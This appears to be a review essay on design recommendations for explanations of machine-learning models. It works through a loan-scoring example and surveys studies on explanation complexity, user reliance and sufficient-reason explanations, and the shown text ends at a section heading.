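# Design recommendations for explanations of machine-learning models

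## What is explained, and what the recommendations say

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model turns a set of inputs, or features, such as an applicant's income and debts, into an output, such as a decision on a loan. It uses a rule that a computer has fitted to past examples, and in many models nobody can follow that rule by reading it. The field has produced dozens of methods for generating explanations, along with advice on what makes an explanation good. *IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) summarizes this advice: explanations should be contrastive and interactive, have low to medium complexity, give users a sense of agency, and present enough information, but only what is relevant.

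### Why a model's output may need explaining

A short decision tree, a handful of if-then rules or a simple weighted sum needs little explanation, because people can understand it by reading it. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) contrasts such directly interpretable models with opaque ones, chiefly neural networks and large collections of decision trees, whose calculations are too long for a person to make sense of. Developers often choose an opaque model because it predicts better on their data, takes less manual preparation or comes ready-made. However, interpretable models can be about as accurate on well-structured data with meaningful features.

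To explain an opaque model, the developer has to add a post-hoc method, a separate procedure that generates explanations after training. Most of these methods approximate the model. LIME, one of the best known, makes slightly altered copies of a single input, collects the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights serve as the explanation. The user therefore sees a description of the approximation, which may not closely match the original model.

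People want explanations for different reasons. A developer is looking for bugs, a doctor has to decide whether to act on a risk score, a regulator checks for discrimination, and a rejected applicant may want to contest the decision or do better next time. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

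These needs differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers how the model behaves in general. The same person can need both. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor who wants an overview while learning to use a system and the reasons for one patient's score during treatment. Speckmann and colleagues read the literature as showing that lay users tend to prefer local explanations, people with more machine-learning expertise use global ones more often, and experts switch between the two.

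### A loan model

An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a bank scores applicants with this formula, with income and debt in thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 40:

Score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years in job − 10 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12, 2 years in the job and 1 missed payment scores 60 − 36 + 8 − 10 = 22, and the bank refuses the loan. The formula is itself a complete global explanation, which opaque models lack.

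The most common kind of local explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that every additive attribution method needs a reference point, and that most of them divide the difference between the actual output and the output at that reference among the features. For example, if the reference is an average applicant with a score of 30, these methods divide the difference between an applicant's score and 30. If the model is a weighted sum, each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

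| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight × gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 2 × (−5) | −10 |
| Debt | 12 | 15 | −3 × (−3) | +9 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | 4 × (−3) | −12 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1.5 | −10 × (−0.5) | +5 |
| Score | 22 | 30 | | −8 |

The short time in the job hurt most, and the debt helped because it is smaller than average. If the reference is all zeros instead of the average applicant, which Sarpong and Commey list as another common choice, the contributions become +60 for income, −36 for debt, +8 for years in the job and −10 for the missed payment. Every sign has flipped, though the model and the applicant are the same. Both sets of numbers are correct, but a user who sees only one, without its reference point, can easily misread it.

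Another problem is that the average applicant, who scores 30, would also be refused. The attribution explains only the 8 points between this applicant and the average, but the applicant is 18 points short of a loan.

SHAP, a widely used method, credits each feature with the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. Besides the reference, its users must choose how to treat the features that are not yet known. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two options. The first breaks the statistical link between known and unknown features, and for a weighted sum it gives exactly the calculation in the table. The second keeps the link, so credit spreads to correlated features. In a model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index, the second still gave body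 mass index some of the credit. Chen and colleagues think each version has its use, and prefer the first for a bank explaining refusals, since the applicant has to deal with the bank's model and not with patterns in the population.

The effects of such choices accumulate. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same output was below 0.5.

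### The questions that explanations answer

An attribution explains why a model gave a particular output, but users have other questions too. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of users' questions from existing methods and earlier research, then extended it through interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. Six of its nine categories concern how the model gets from inputs to outputs, and questions in each of these six can be answered for the loan model.

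| Question | What the user wants to know | Answer for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| How | The model's general logic | The scoring formula |
| Why | Reasons for this output | Short time in the job (−12) and low income (−10), against the average applicant |
| Why not | Reasons the expected output did not occur | The score is 22, and approval needs 40 |
| What if | The output for a changed input | With a debt of 6, the score would be 40 and the bank would approve |
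| How to be that | Changes that would give another output | An income of 39, with the rest unchanged |
| How to still be this | Changes that leave the output as it is | Any income below 39, with the rest unchanged |

The other three categories cover the model's performance, the data behind it, and what a user can expect from its output or do with it. Category names vary between authors, and Speckmann and colleagues, for instance, use "When" for what the table lists as "How to be that".

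Liao and colleagues match each method to the questions it can answer. Feature attributions go with "why", while counterfactual explanations, which state changes to the input that would have produced a different output, go mainly with "how to be that". But users with the same goal may ask different questions, so a designer cannot reliably infer the question from the goal. Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Why these Explanations?*, recall earlier experiments in which users wanted to know how a mobile app would behave in a new situation. Some asked "what if", and others tried the situation out and then asked "why". A user who asks "why" may also only want to see the inputs. This is a reasonable argument for offering several kinds of explanation, but it does not show whether users do better with them.

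### The list and its sources

Speckmann and colleagues drew their recommendations from a literature review, as groundwork for a prototype interface. They give each item a sentence or less and cite two or three works for most of them:

- Explanations should be contrastive, meaning that they answer "why this rather than that?", and interactive, meaning that the user can select, change or question their content. The sources are Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Mueller and colleagues' *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), and Wanner and colleagues' *A Social Evaluation of the Perceived Goodness of Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022).
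- They should have low to medium complexity, complexity being how much a person must process, such as the number of features or rules. The sources are Ali and colleagues' *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023), Herm and colleagues' *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by their Explainability!* (2023), and Ramon and colleagues' *How Should Artificial Intelligence Explain Itself?* (2021).
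- They should give users a sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what happens. The sources are Bertrand and colleagues' *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023) and Burton, Stein and Jensen's *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (2020).
- They should present only relevant but sufficient information, which Speckmann and colleagues propose to achieve by tailoring explanations to their audience. The sources are Miller and Mueller and colleagues again.

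Only Wanner and colleagues recommend that users should perceive explanations as intuitive, understandable, useful and, above all, trustworthy. The other recommendations describe changes a designer can make, such as shortening an explanation or adding a contrast, while this one describes a result the designer hopes for. Users can also perceive an explanation as trustworthy when it isn't.

The list has no numbers and no order of priority, so a designer cannot tell from it how many features make an explanation "medium", or which item should take priority when two conflict. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) sets out ten design principles of its own and warns that pursuing one can work against another. Filtering out detail to spare the user effort may remove a caveat that a practitioner needs in a high-stakes case. Simplifying for novices may drop an important qualification,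 and novices are the least likely to notice the omission.

### Miller's review

Miller's 2019 paper in *Artificial Intelligence* is the basis for three of the properties on the list: contrast, interaction and the selection of relevant information. Miller complained that XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. To find something better, Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and reported four findings.

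People ask for contrastive explanations. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. Miller calls what occurred the fact, and the alternative the person has in mind the foil. If a program labels a picture "spider" and the user expected "beetle", the useful answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, with no need to mention eyes or wings. The foil matters because an answer that suits one foil can fail for another. "She was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. The claim that every why-question has a foil is contested. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind.

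Explanations are also selected. People pick one or two causes from a possibly endless set, and cognitive biases affect which ones they pick. Probabilities rarely help, because a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless it comes with a cause. A refused applicant who hears that most people with similar records default will probably want to know why they default. Finally, explanations are social. The explainer adjusts to what the listener already seems to believe, as in a conversation.

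All of this evidence is about people explaining things to each other. Miller limited the review to "everyday" explanations of particular events and did not survey XAI methods, so the findings do not show that people make better use of a model when its explanations have these properties. Miller connects the two with an argument from de Graaf and Malle: people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, so they will expect the sort of explanation they expect from people. That is plausible, but an explanation can meet a user's expectations without making the user better at spotting wrong outputs. Miller notes a related problem: the explainer and the recipient may want different things. An explainer who wants to win trust may do better to give a less likely but more convincing cause than the true one.

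### What studies measure

Whether an explanation "works" depends on which outcome a study measures, and six outcomes recur. Participants report three of these themselves. Preference is which explanation they would choose, and perceived understanding is how well they say they understand the model. Trust is the third, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) adopts the definition "perceived confidence in a system's competence". Researchers measure the other three by observing what participants do. Objective understanding is how well they do on a test, usually predicting the model's outputs for new cases. Reliance is how far they follow the model's output when making their own decisions, and decision accuracy is how often their final decisions are right.

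High reliance can be good or bad, depending on the case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting a wrong output and under-reliance as rejecting a right one. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell right outputs from wrong ones and act on the difference. Someone who accepts every output of a fairly accurate model will score well on accuracy even if they can't tell which outputs are wrong. Trust is a poor substitute for any of these measures, since people may have to rely on a system they distrust.

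*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 participants looked at line charts with highlighted regions and predicted which of two labels a simulated AI would assign. For some participants the highlights matched the region that determined the label, and for others they matched only 85%, 70% or 55% of it. Perceived understanding, which participants rated themselves, tracked objective understanding, measured by their test results, only when the highlights were fully correct. This finding is only suggestive, because the analysis was exploratory and each group had about 50 people. Still, users of real post-hoc methods are generally in the position of the other three groups, with explanations whose correctness they cannot check. Objective understanding also has more than one part, since some participants predicted the labels well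 but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

People can also prefer and trust explanations that are less helpful for making decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to decide whether the fat content exceeded some percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants caught the AI's errors better with the similar meals, but they preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more. In a separate experiment, participants had to predict the AI's answer, and they preferred and trusted the similar meals more. So results from a prediction test may not carry over to decisions. Buçinca and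 colleagues sensibly suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it.

Explanations can make people rely more on a model without clearly making their decisions more accurate. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with the output of a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the output, and four groups also saw explanations, each group using a different interface. Average agreement with the model was 74% without explanations and between 85% and 89% with them. Accuracy was 62% without explanations and between 63% and 67% with them, and these differences were not statistically significant.

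When participants initially disagreed with the model, explanations made them more willing to follow it whether or not it was right, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. When the model was right and the participant wrong, people without explanations switched to the model's answer 35% of the time. The four groups with explanations switched 48% to 60% of the time, although only one of them differed significantly from the group without. When the participant was right and the model wrong, people without explanations kept their own answer 57% of the time, compared with 11% to 29% for people with explanations.

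The evidence for explanations looks strongest for trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found a significant positive correlation between explainability and trust, with large differences between studies. But *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust and only modestly with task accuracy. Reliance, the outcome that caused the trouble in the loan experiment, gets much less attention, at least in medicine, where the healthcare review lists two references for reliance and 24 for users' understanding of a model's behaviour.

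## How complex an explanation should be

Whether an explanation has low or medium complexity depends on the measure. Researchers use at least five measures, and the same explanation can be simple by one and complex by another.

### Measures of complexity

The most common measure of complexity is the number of features. For the refused loan applicant, an explanation that cites only income and years in the job has two features, and the full attribution has four. This count suits attributions and counterfactuals, but explanations take many other forms. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) lists twelve that need no technical knowledge, including decision trees, rules and similar past cases. For rules, researchers usually count the lines and the terms in each line.

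A third measure is the number of new concepts. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". These may be raw features or concepts that combine several features. The bank could define a "steady" applicant as one with at least five years in the job and no missed payments, then write its rules about steady applicants. This makes the rules shorter, but the reader has to learn the concept first.

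The other two measures are word count and reading time. Reading time works for every form of explanation, but in experiments it usually includes the time participants spend working out an answer.

Sentence structure also affects how complex an explanation is. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024) separate "dimensional" complexity, the number of features, from "structural" complexity, the form of the statement. "The bank refused because of your income and debt" and "even if your income were higher, but your debt were also higher, the bank would still refuse" both mention two features, but the second takes more effort to follow.

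### Reasons for a limit

Arguments for limiting an explanation's complexity usually start from working memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, point out that an item can be a whole chunk of information. For example, the nine letters CIAFBINSA become three items for anyone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. Seven is a weak basis for a maximum, because how much readers can hold in mind depends on what they already know. A loan officer can probably take in more features than an applicant can. Miller's limit also applies to memory, and readers can look back at an explanation on a screen instead of remembering it all.

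People also prefer simple causes. Research by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and others found that people consider simple explanations both better and more likely to be true. This suggests that short explanations will be popular, but it is also a reason for caution, since a user may accept one because it is short.

Narayanan and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, suggest that longer explanations might help by prompting people to think more slowly and carefully. They also cite Kulesza and colleagues (2013), who found that more complete explanations helped users of a recommender system accurately understand how it worked. However, they also cite Bussone and colleagues (2015), who found that overly detailed explanations from a clinical system raised trust but led to overreliance, while short or absent explanations prevented overreliance but lowered trust.

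### Three features or six

Of the three works that Speckmann and colleagues cite for low to medium complexity, only one is known to have varied the number of features. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, which Speckmann and colleagues cite under another title, used choice-based conjoint analysis. In this method from market research, people choose repeatedly between products that differ in several attributes at once, and a statistical model estimates how much each attribute contributes to their choices. Here the products were explanations, and they had three attributes:

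- Format: a counterfactual, a "one-sided" ranking of the features that counted towards the decision, or a "two-sided" ranking that also included features that counted against it.
- Complexity: three features, which Ramon and colleagues call low, or six, which they call moderate.
- Specificity: detailed features, such as the websites a person had visited, or broader ones, such as categories of websites.

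Each question described a fictional person and asked which of two explanations the respondent would prefer in that person's place. The two were always a counterfactual and a ranking, one with three features and the other with six.

In the first study, 216 respondents answered six questions about targeted advertisements and six about refused loans. In the second, 960 respondents each answered six questions about one of four situations: the approval or refusal of either a mortgage or a small loan for a laptop. All respondents came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

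The analysis gives each level of an attribute a part-worth, a number for how much it adds to an explanation's appeal. The part-worths within an attribute sum to zero. If *d* is the total part-worth of the first explanation minus that of the second, the chance that a respondent chooses the first is

e^*d* / (1 + e^*d*)

For refused loans in the first study, a length of six features had an average part-worth of 0.461 and a length of three had −0.461. So *d* is 0.922 for two explanations that differ only in length, and a respondent with average part-worths would choose the longer one 72% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for every situation.

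| Situation | Part-worth of six features (95% interval) | Chance of choosing six over three | Part-worth of a counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertisement | 0.324 (0.165 to 0.482) | 66% | −0.437 |
| Refused loan, first study | 0.461 (0.310 to 0.639) | 72% | 0.131 |
| Approved small loan | 0.383 (0.162 to 0.589) | 68% | −0.917 |
| Approved mortgage | 0.350 (0.081 to 0.581) | 67% | −0.996 |
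| Refused small loan | 0.034 (−0.130 to 0.184) | 52% | −0.154 |
| Refused mortgage | 0.283 (0.116 to 0.441) | 64% | 0.023 |

Respondents preferred six features in every situation except the refusal of a small loan, where the difference was not significant. This supports "medium" complexity over "low", so it is evidence against half of the recommendation that cites it.

Counterfactuals were unpopular for approved loans, and for advertisements people clearly preferred one-sided rankings. For refused loans, no format was significantly ahead. Ramon and colleagues had predicted this pattern. A counterfactual describes how a refused applicant could have got the loan, or how an approved applicant could have lost it. But the formats also differed in other ways, such as visual presentation and use of numbers, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the counterfactual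 content.

Respondents in Ramon and colleagues' study chose on behalf of someone else, though their choices may still reflect their own preferences, since people tend to project these onto others. They did not have to use the explanation, and the researchers did not measure understanding, trust or acceptance of the decision. Ramon and colleagues expect preference for an explanation to fall once it has a large number of features, but they tested no more than six, so they could not determine at what number this happens.

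The analysis also estimates a single effect of length for all formats. This is questionable because each feature added to a ranking gives an applicant another reason for the decision, while a longer counterfactual lists more things that would have to change to get a different decision. An applicant might well want a longer ranking but a shorter counterfactual.

Liedeker and colleagues found something similar with smaller explanations. Their 280 participants rated explanations that cited one, two or three features used by a credit-risk model. Fewer than 75% found one-feature explanations understandable, compared with more than 80% for two or three features, and two features scored slightly higher than three. Only about 35% thought one feature gave sufficient detail, compared with 50% for two and 60% for three.

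Liedeker and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" at medium complexity, but its position depended on the form of explanation. Simple statements of reasons became more understandable with each added feature, counterfactuals stayed about the same, and "even if" statements became less understandable. Studies also label complexity differently, with three features counting as high for Liedeker and colleagues but low for Ramon and colleagues.

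### Medical students' ratings

The second work behind the recommendation is *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022). In two experiments, people recruited online as medical students rated from 1 to 7 how well various explanations explained a model's output.

The first experiment compared five kinds of model, each shown with whatever explanation it provides by itself. For a model of heart disease with 13 features, 100 participants gave a decision tree a median rating of 6, a random forest 5, a linear regression 4, a support vector machine (another standard classifier) 3.5 and a neural network 2. The random forest combined 100 decision trees, so it was far more complex than a single tree. Herm and colleagues suspect that it scored almost as well because participants did not see all of its trees. If so, the ratings depended on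 how much of a model participants saw and little on how complex it was. When another 101 participants rated models that detect tumours in brain scans, the tree and the forest both dropped to 4.

The second experiment used only brain scans and a single neural network, which was correct about 89% of the time. Each of the 98 participants rated five types of explanation and a version with no explanation.

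| Type | What participants saw | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Why | The areas of this scan that mattered for the output | 6 |
| Similar examples | Similar scans with the model's output for each | 6 |
| Why not | The areas of this scan that did not matter | 5 |
| How to | Changes to the scan that would alter the output | 4 |
| How | The areas that matter to the model in general | 3 |
| No explanation | The output alone | 2 |

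The differences between explanation types were significant, except between "why not" and "how to". Herm and colleagues infer that people prefer explanations that take less cognitive effort, which links the experiment to complexity. However, they did not measure effort or vary the amount of information within any type.

The explanations at the top and bottom of the table fit the inference poorly. "Why" and "how" explanations looked about equally complex, since both appeared as white areas on an image. Yet their medians were three points apart. The similar examples tied for first place even though they involved several images. A simpler reading is that participants wanted to know about the scan in front of them, which would support local explanations of any length for this kind of user. Herm and colleagues also did not test whether any explanation improved the participants' own judgements,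 though they assume that ratings and performance go together.

In the third work, a literature review titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ali and colleagues (2023) examined 410 articles published between January 2016 and October 2022. They advocate tailoring the content of explanations to specific types of user, which supports varying complexity with the audience but doesn't single out a low or medium level.

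### Tests of performance

Experiments that gave people a task to perform tell more about the costs of complexity than preferences and ratings do.

In an early study, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared how well people understand decision tables, decision trees and rules. According to Liedeker and colleagues, the main result was that participants answered less accurately and felt less confident with larger representations. Narayanan and colleagues also report that participants in this credit-scoring task did better with decision tables than with the alternatives.

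Narayanan and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity make explanations hardest to use. They invented aliens with preferences for food and medicine, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge, and wrote sets of rules by hand in the style of a machine-learning model. For example, an alien might want vegetables or grains on a rainy weekend. Participants saw the rules, the situation and a recommendation, and had to check whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The researchers recruited 600 people and kept 452 after excluding those who failed the practice questions or took far too long.

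Each extra line of rules added 3 to 4 seconds to the response time, and each new concept added 5 to 8 seconds. Participants were also 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time it was needed instead of defining it once and then using its name. This was unexpected, because defining terms is a standard way to make a text easier to read. Definitions may slow readers down by making them look in two places.

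*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to three tasks: checking a recommendation, predicting one, and judging whether a change in the situation would make a recommendation right or wrong. Among the 367 participants left after exclusions, each new concept again added about 6 seconds, while each line added only about 1 second. The effect of length was significant in just one of the two domains, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which one. Repeating a term in several rules made no significant difference.

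A new concept added as much time as five or six lines in this study, and as much as about two lines in the earlier one. A designer who shortens a set of rules by inventing concepts may therefore make the rules slower to use.

These changes had little effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effects. In the earlier study, accuracy fell slightly with more lines, and in the medical domain it rose slightly with more new concepts. But both studies told participants to be accurate first and fast second, so extra difficulty would mostly make them slower. Both also excluded people who failed the practice questions, who are the most likely to make mistakes with a long explanation. Participants rated longer explanations as harder to use, although Lage and colleagues warn that paid online workers may dislike anything that slows them down.

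In these experiments the correct answer was always whatever followed from the rules. In practice the model can be wrong, and a user needs to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether users do, in four experiments with 3,800 participants who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, and for each version some participants saw the weights and others did not. All participants saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model varied.

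For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict (*g*), then saw its prediction (*m*), and then gave their own estimate of the price (*p*). A low simulation error, |*m* − *g*|, means that the participant understands the model, and a low deviation from the model, |*m* − *p*|, means that the participant follows it.

Participants who saw two features with their weights had the lowest simulation error, as expected. Those who saw eight features with their weights had the highest, so they predicted the model's output less accurately than people who saw no weights. Their own estimates were also the least accurate and the furthest from the model's predictions. The comparisons between this group and the others were not planned in advance, but the same pattern appeared in the first two experiments. These results are the best evidence for a limit on complexity, at least for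 laypeople who have to do arithmetic with the explanation.

But better understanding didn't lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, people who saw two features with weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw eight features without weights. Following it more closely would have improved their predictions, since the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment they added a note that pointed out unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups essentially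 disappeared. Warning people that a particular case is unusual may therefore help them detect errors more than shortening the explanation of the model.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model's explanations are prose, so word count is the natural measure of their complexity. Longer explanations also make the model's answers more convincing, an effect that is less visible when explanations are lists of features.

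Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were trivia or hard questions from general and professional exams, so participants usually couldn't check the answers themselves. In the experiment on length, 179 participants saw explanations at three lengths and with three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations increased their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Wording that matched the probability the model assigned to its answer made people's estimates more accurate and improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

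The models in this study are old, and newer ones are right far more often. But readers who take length as a sign of quality will still be misled when a long answer is wrong.

Giving people any explanation can make them rely more on a model, even when it is wrong. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations raised participants' accuracy to 78% when the model was right and lowered it to 17% when the model was wrong. They also made participants less likely to ask a follow-up question. Keeping explanations short does not prevent overreliance. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem were most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a succinct explanation.

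Length is hard to separate from content because longer texts usually say more. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) addresses this problem for recommendations. Some explanations were longer because they mentioned other people's choices or a benefit of the sustainable option. These additions influenced what participants chose, but the difference in word count did not predict their choices. The range of plausible effects was wide, but the result suggests that the content of the extra words matters more than their number.

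The time an explanation takes to read is also a drawback in itself. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made people's responses slower and more variable in timing. They also increased reliance on the model without increasing average accuracy.

### What a shorter explanation can hide

All these measures count what is in an explanation and ignore what the designer left out. The loan model shows why that matters. The applicant's four contributions, measured against the average applicant's score of 30, are:

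−12 (years in job) − 10 (income) + 9 (debt) + 5 (missed payments) = −8

A common way to shorten an attribution is to keep only the largest numbers. With two features, the applicant sees −12 and −10, which add up to −22. Anyone who assumes that no other features contributed will conclude that the score is 8, when it is 22. The applicant also won't learn that a smaller debt and fewer missed payments than average offset 14 of the 22 points lost. A one-sided ranking like those Ramon and colleagues tested would omit the same two features, however long it was.

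The omission could affect what the applicant does next. The first item on the short list is years in the job, which the applicant can increase only by waiting. Debt is not on the list, though the applicant could get the loan by paying off half of what they owe.

A third line reading "all other features: +14" would make the lines add up to the total and take almost no time to read. It works less well for a model with hundreds of features, where a remainder of +1 could consist of +50 and −49. In that case the designer might give the positive and negative remainders separately. Neither approach shows whether the listed features would be sufficient to determine the decision by themselves.

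### Letting users choose the level of detail

"Low to medium" is a rule of thumb. In the experiments, people took longer to process explanations with more rules and concepts, and eight visible weights were too many for laypeople who had to predict a model's output. But no study here found a level of complexity that works across tasks. Among the works cited for the recommendation, only one varied the number of features, and its results favoured the longer option. A designer could reasonably start with two to six features and then test the explanation on users' actual task.

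Alternatively, a system can offer several levels of detail and let users pick. Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2023) built this into a system that recommends scientific papers, described in *Interactive Explanation with Varying Level of Details*. The basic level shows the interests the system has inferred from the user's publications and uses colour to mark how a recommended paper relates to them. The intermediate level adds a chart of how similar the paper's keywords are to each interest. The advanced level goes through the steps of the algorithm.

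Guesmi and colleagues interviewed 14 students and researchers who had tried basic, intermediate and advanced explanations, and found that the preferred level depended on the purpose. Eight participants chose the intermediate level for deciding whether a paper was relevant, four chose the advanced and two the basic. Eight chose the advanced level for making the system transparent, and four chose the intermediate. Most said they would open the advanced level at least once but not often.

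Computer scientists tended to skip the advanced level because they felt they already knew how such an algorithm works, while some lay users wanted more explanation of its technical terms. Assigning levels by expertise would have given some of these users the wrong level, which is a good argument for letting users choose. All 14 participants wanted to keep that option. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study cannot show that choosing a level improves understanding or decisions.

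Extra detail can also be evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could open the documents that an AI system had used for its advice. They overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information, regardless of whether they also saw an explanation or whether the advice was correct. But participants who said they relied more on the system tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less were more likely to use the documents. If that pattern holds elsewhere, optional detail will mostly reach people who are already inclined to check, so designers should not put important warnings only there.

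## Giving only relevant but sufficient information

An explanation should include all the information the user needs and nothing else. This recommendation is hard to apply because researchers use "sufficient" in three ways. An explanation can contain enough information to determine the model's output, to serve the user's purpose, or to keep the user from drawing false conclusions. An explanation that is sufficient in one of these senses may not be sufficient in the others.

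Speckmann and colleagues seem to use "sufficient" to mean enough for a person's purpose, since they propose to follow this recommendation by tailoring explanations to their audience. Algorithms that compute "sufficient" explanations instead find which features determine the model's output, without using any information about the audience. A developer who runs one of these algorithms may wrongly think the system now follows the recommendation.

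### Enough to fix the output

A set of features is sufficient for a case if their values fix the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Formally, a set of features *S* is sufficient for a model *f* and a case *x* if *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible case *z* that has the same values as *x* on the features in *S*. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

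*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) introduced minimal sufficient sets as "PI-explanations". In one of its examples, a college applicant's poor entrance exam and poor grades were enough for a refusal, whatever else was in the application. PI-explanations are now also called "sufficient reasons" and "abductive explanations" (*Logic for Explainable AI*, 2023).

Suppose the loan model's features are whole numbers: income from 10 to 60, debt from 0 to 30, years in the job from 0 to 10, and missed payments from 0 to 3. The refused applicant's income of 30, debt of 12 and 2 years in the job give 60 − 36 + 8 = 32 points before any missed payments. Missed payments only lower the score, so it cannot reach the 40 needed for approval, and these three features are sufficient to explain the refusal. They are also minimal, because the score could pass 40 if any one of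 them could vary. It could reach 92 if income varied, 68 if debt did, and 64 if years in the job did.

A sufficient set lists the values that together rule out any other decision. This set has to include debt, even though the attribution gave it +9 in the applicant's favour, because someone with the same income and years in the job but no debt could get the loan.

The applicant's refusal has only one minimal sufficient set, but many decisions have several. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes a college model that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and also have high grades, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before. The exam and the work experience are together sufficient, and so are the exam and the earlier application. Neither set is logically preferable, so the designer has to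 choose between them.

That choice can hide other reasons that would also have been sufficient. A second model in the same paper also accepts a rich hometown in place of high grades. Susan passed the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich hometown. An explanation that cites only the exam and the grades would be minimal and correct, but Susan would not learn that her hometown would have worked just as well as her grades. Darwiche and Hirth's "complete reason" avoids this problem by joining all the minimal sets with "or", but a decision can have very many such sets.

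Exact values also make sufficient sets needlessly narrow when features are numerical. The refused applicant's set matches only one combination of income, debt and years out of 51 × 31 × 11 = 17,391. But the model also refuses anyone with an income of up to 30, a debt of at least 12 and no more than 2 years in the job. These ranges match 1,197 combinations, or about 7%, so the reader learns much more about the model from them. Some reasons are simpler to state as a relation between features than as values or ranges. In one example from *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), the output stays the same as long as two features have equal values.

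Whether a set is sufficient also depends on which cases are possible. The loan calculation let every feature vary independently, so it included applicants who may not exist. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) proposes discarding impossible cases before computing the explanation. For instance, if nobody with an income of 30 had a debt below 10, an applicant with that income and 2 years in the job could score at most 60 − 30 + 8 = 38. Income and years would then be sufficient, and the explanation would leave out debt, although the bank's formula would still use it.

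### How Anchors finds a short rule

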